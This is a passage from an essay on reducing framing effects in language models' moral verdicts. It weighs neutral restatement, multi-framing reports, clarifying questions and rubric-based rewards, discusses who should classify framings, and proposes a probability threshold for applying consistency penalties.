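One option is to have the model restate the case neutrally before judging it. If two sisters' accounts lead to the same restatement, they get the same verdict, and each sister can check the restatement and correct it. But neutral words can be hard to find. The model has to call the post "unsafe", "contested", both or neither, and with any of these it answers the question that the developer hoped to avoid. Retelling can also change verdicts by itself, as it did for more than a fifth of the Reddit dilemmas. Hwang and colleagues tried a related prompt that made models take a third-person perspective. The prompt raised the share of decisions that changed with framing from 32% to 53% in their Qwen model, although this test didn't include a written restatement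 that the user could correct.

The model could instead judge the case under several framings and report any difference. It might tell the moderator, "I would remove this post if it is a threat to people, but not if it is only a controversial opinion." This is more informative than an average because it shows the user which framings change the verdict. However, the result depends on which framings the model generates, and the FRAGILE examples show how easily a rewrite can add or drop a fact. The model must also judge the case several times under each framing to separate the framing's effect from noise. Even a reliable difference doesn't establish whether the framing should affect the verdict.

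When the framings suggest different facts, the simplest remedy is to ask for the missing fact. A model told about the surgeon could ask for the usual death rate. The Reddit forum has a standard reply for such situations, "more information needed", and van Nuenen and Sachdeva included it among the possible verdicts. But their models had to judge each account without questioning the narrator, which a chatbot can do in conversation.

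A model should ask the user a question only if the answer could change its verdict. If a surgeon forged the patient's signature, for example, the model has little reason to ask about the operation's death rate, which hardly matters to the verdict. The user may not know the answer, or may lie, and a model that asks too many questions becomes useless. Asking also can't remove an effect of emphasis when both versions of the case already contain all the facts.

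A developer could also reward the model for its reasoning and leave the verdict open. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion names something an answer should or shouldn't contain and is weighted by importance. In a check on 30 scenarios, strong arguments for opposite conclusions received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour one side, though 30 are too few to rule out a modest bias. Using the same criteria for every framing of a case would reward a model for noticing the broken promise wherever it appears in the story, but the model could still reach a different verdict for each framing.

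All of these procedures depend on somebody's view of what matters. Someone has to decide which facts to include in a neutral restatement, which one to ask about, or which to list as criteria. Asking or restating lets the user see that choice and object to it, whereas training with a consistency penalty hides it in the model's weights.

### Who sorts, and what mistakes cost

In existing datasets, researchers and language models have done most of the sorting. Hwang and colleagues used a model to check their rewrites and had three graduate-level researchers score a sample. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, a model added details meant to be irrelevant, and two experts reviewed a sample until they agreed almost completely, which took 30 cases.

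Relying on a model to decide which framing effects to remove is circular, because a model that could sort framings correctly would already have the moral sensitivity the training is meant to produce. *A Scalable Approach* makes this objection to using language models as moral judges. Experts and the public have limitations too. Of the philosophers who wrote the *MOREBENCH* criteria, 74% were men and 55% came from the United States. Online surveys can reach a broader group, but *A Scalable Approach* cites one study in which up to 45% of submissions contained answers written with help from a language model.

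Dividing the work would help. Ordinary readers can report what they infer from each text, since this depends on how people understand language. A varied panel can then judge whether the inferred facts matter, preferably without seeing the verdicts. Andow's results give some hope that framing affects these judgments less. The developer should publish the sorted list with the panel's disagreements so that outsiders can challenge it.

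Which framing effects to remove also depends on what the model is for. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a model used for legal work may need to hold strictly to rules, while a personal assistant may need to respond to relationships and emotions. This is partly because they answer different questions. If a man smuggles medicine for his daughter, their relationship may not affect whether he broke the law, but it probably affects whether he deserves blame. A developer should therefore decide which framings matter for each question, rather than once for all uses.

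Developers will still misclassify some framings. One of the worse mistakes is treating an informative framing as irrelevant, because the consistency penalty then trains the model to ignore a fact. This mistake is hard to notice because the model's consistency score improves. Decisions can become more stable while accuracy falls, as happened when VALIGN, which edits a model's internal state to reduce framing effects, was applied to Mistral. Mistral's decisions became more stable overall, but its accuracy on conflicts between social roles with value-laden framing fell by 18.8 points to 42.1%. Qwen's accuracy on the same kind of conflict rose under every framing, by up to 16.5 points.

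If the developer instead treats an irrelevant framing as informative, the model keeps a bias that interested parties can exploit and that may disadvantage people who write less well. This mistake is easier to find, because the model's verdicts still visibly differ between framings, and the developer can correct it later by merging the groups. A bad contrast pair, however, teaches the model that a trivial fact matters, and a directional test based on the same mistaken belief will count the error as a success.

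These costs suggest a rule for doubtful pairs. Let P be the probability that a framing is irrelevant, and suppose that wrongly removing a relevant difference is k times as bad as leaving an irrelevant one in place. The penalty is worth applying only if

P > k / (1 + k)

If overlooking a relevant fact is four times as bad as being swayed by an irrelevant framing, the developer should be more than 80% sure that a framing is irrelevant before training the model to ignore it. Changing the order of the answer options easily meets that threshold. The two descriptions of the post don't, so the developer should either repair them or leave them out of both the penalty and the contrast pairs.
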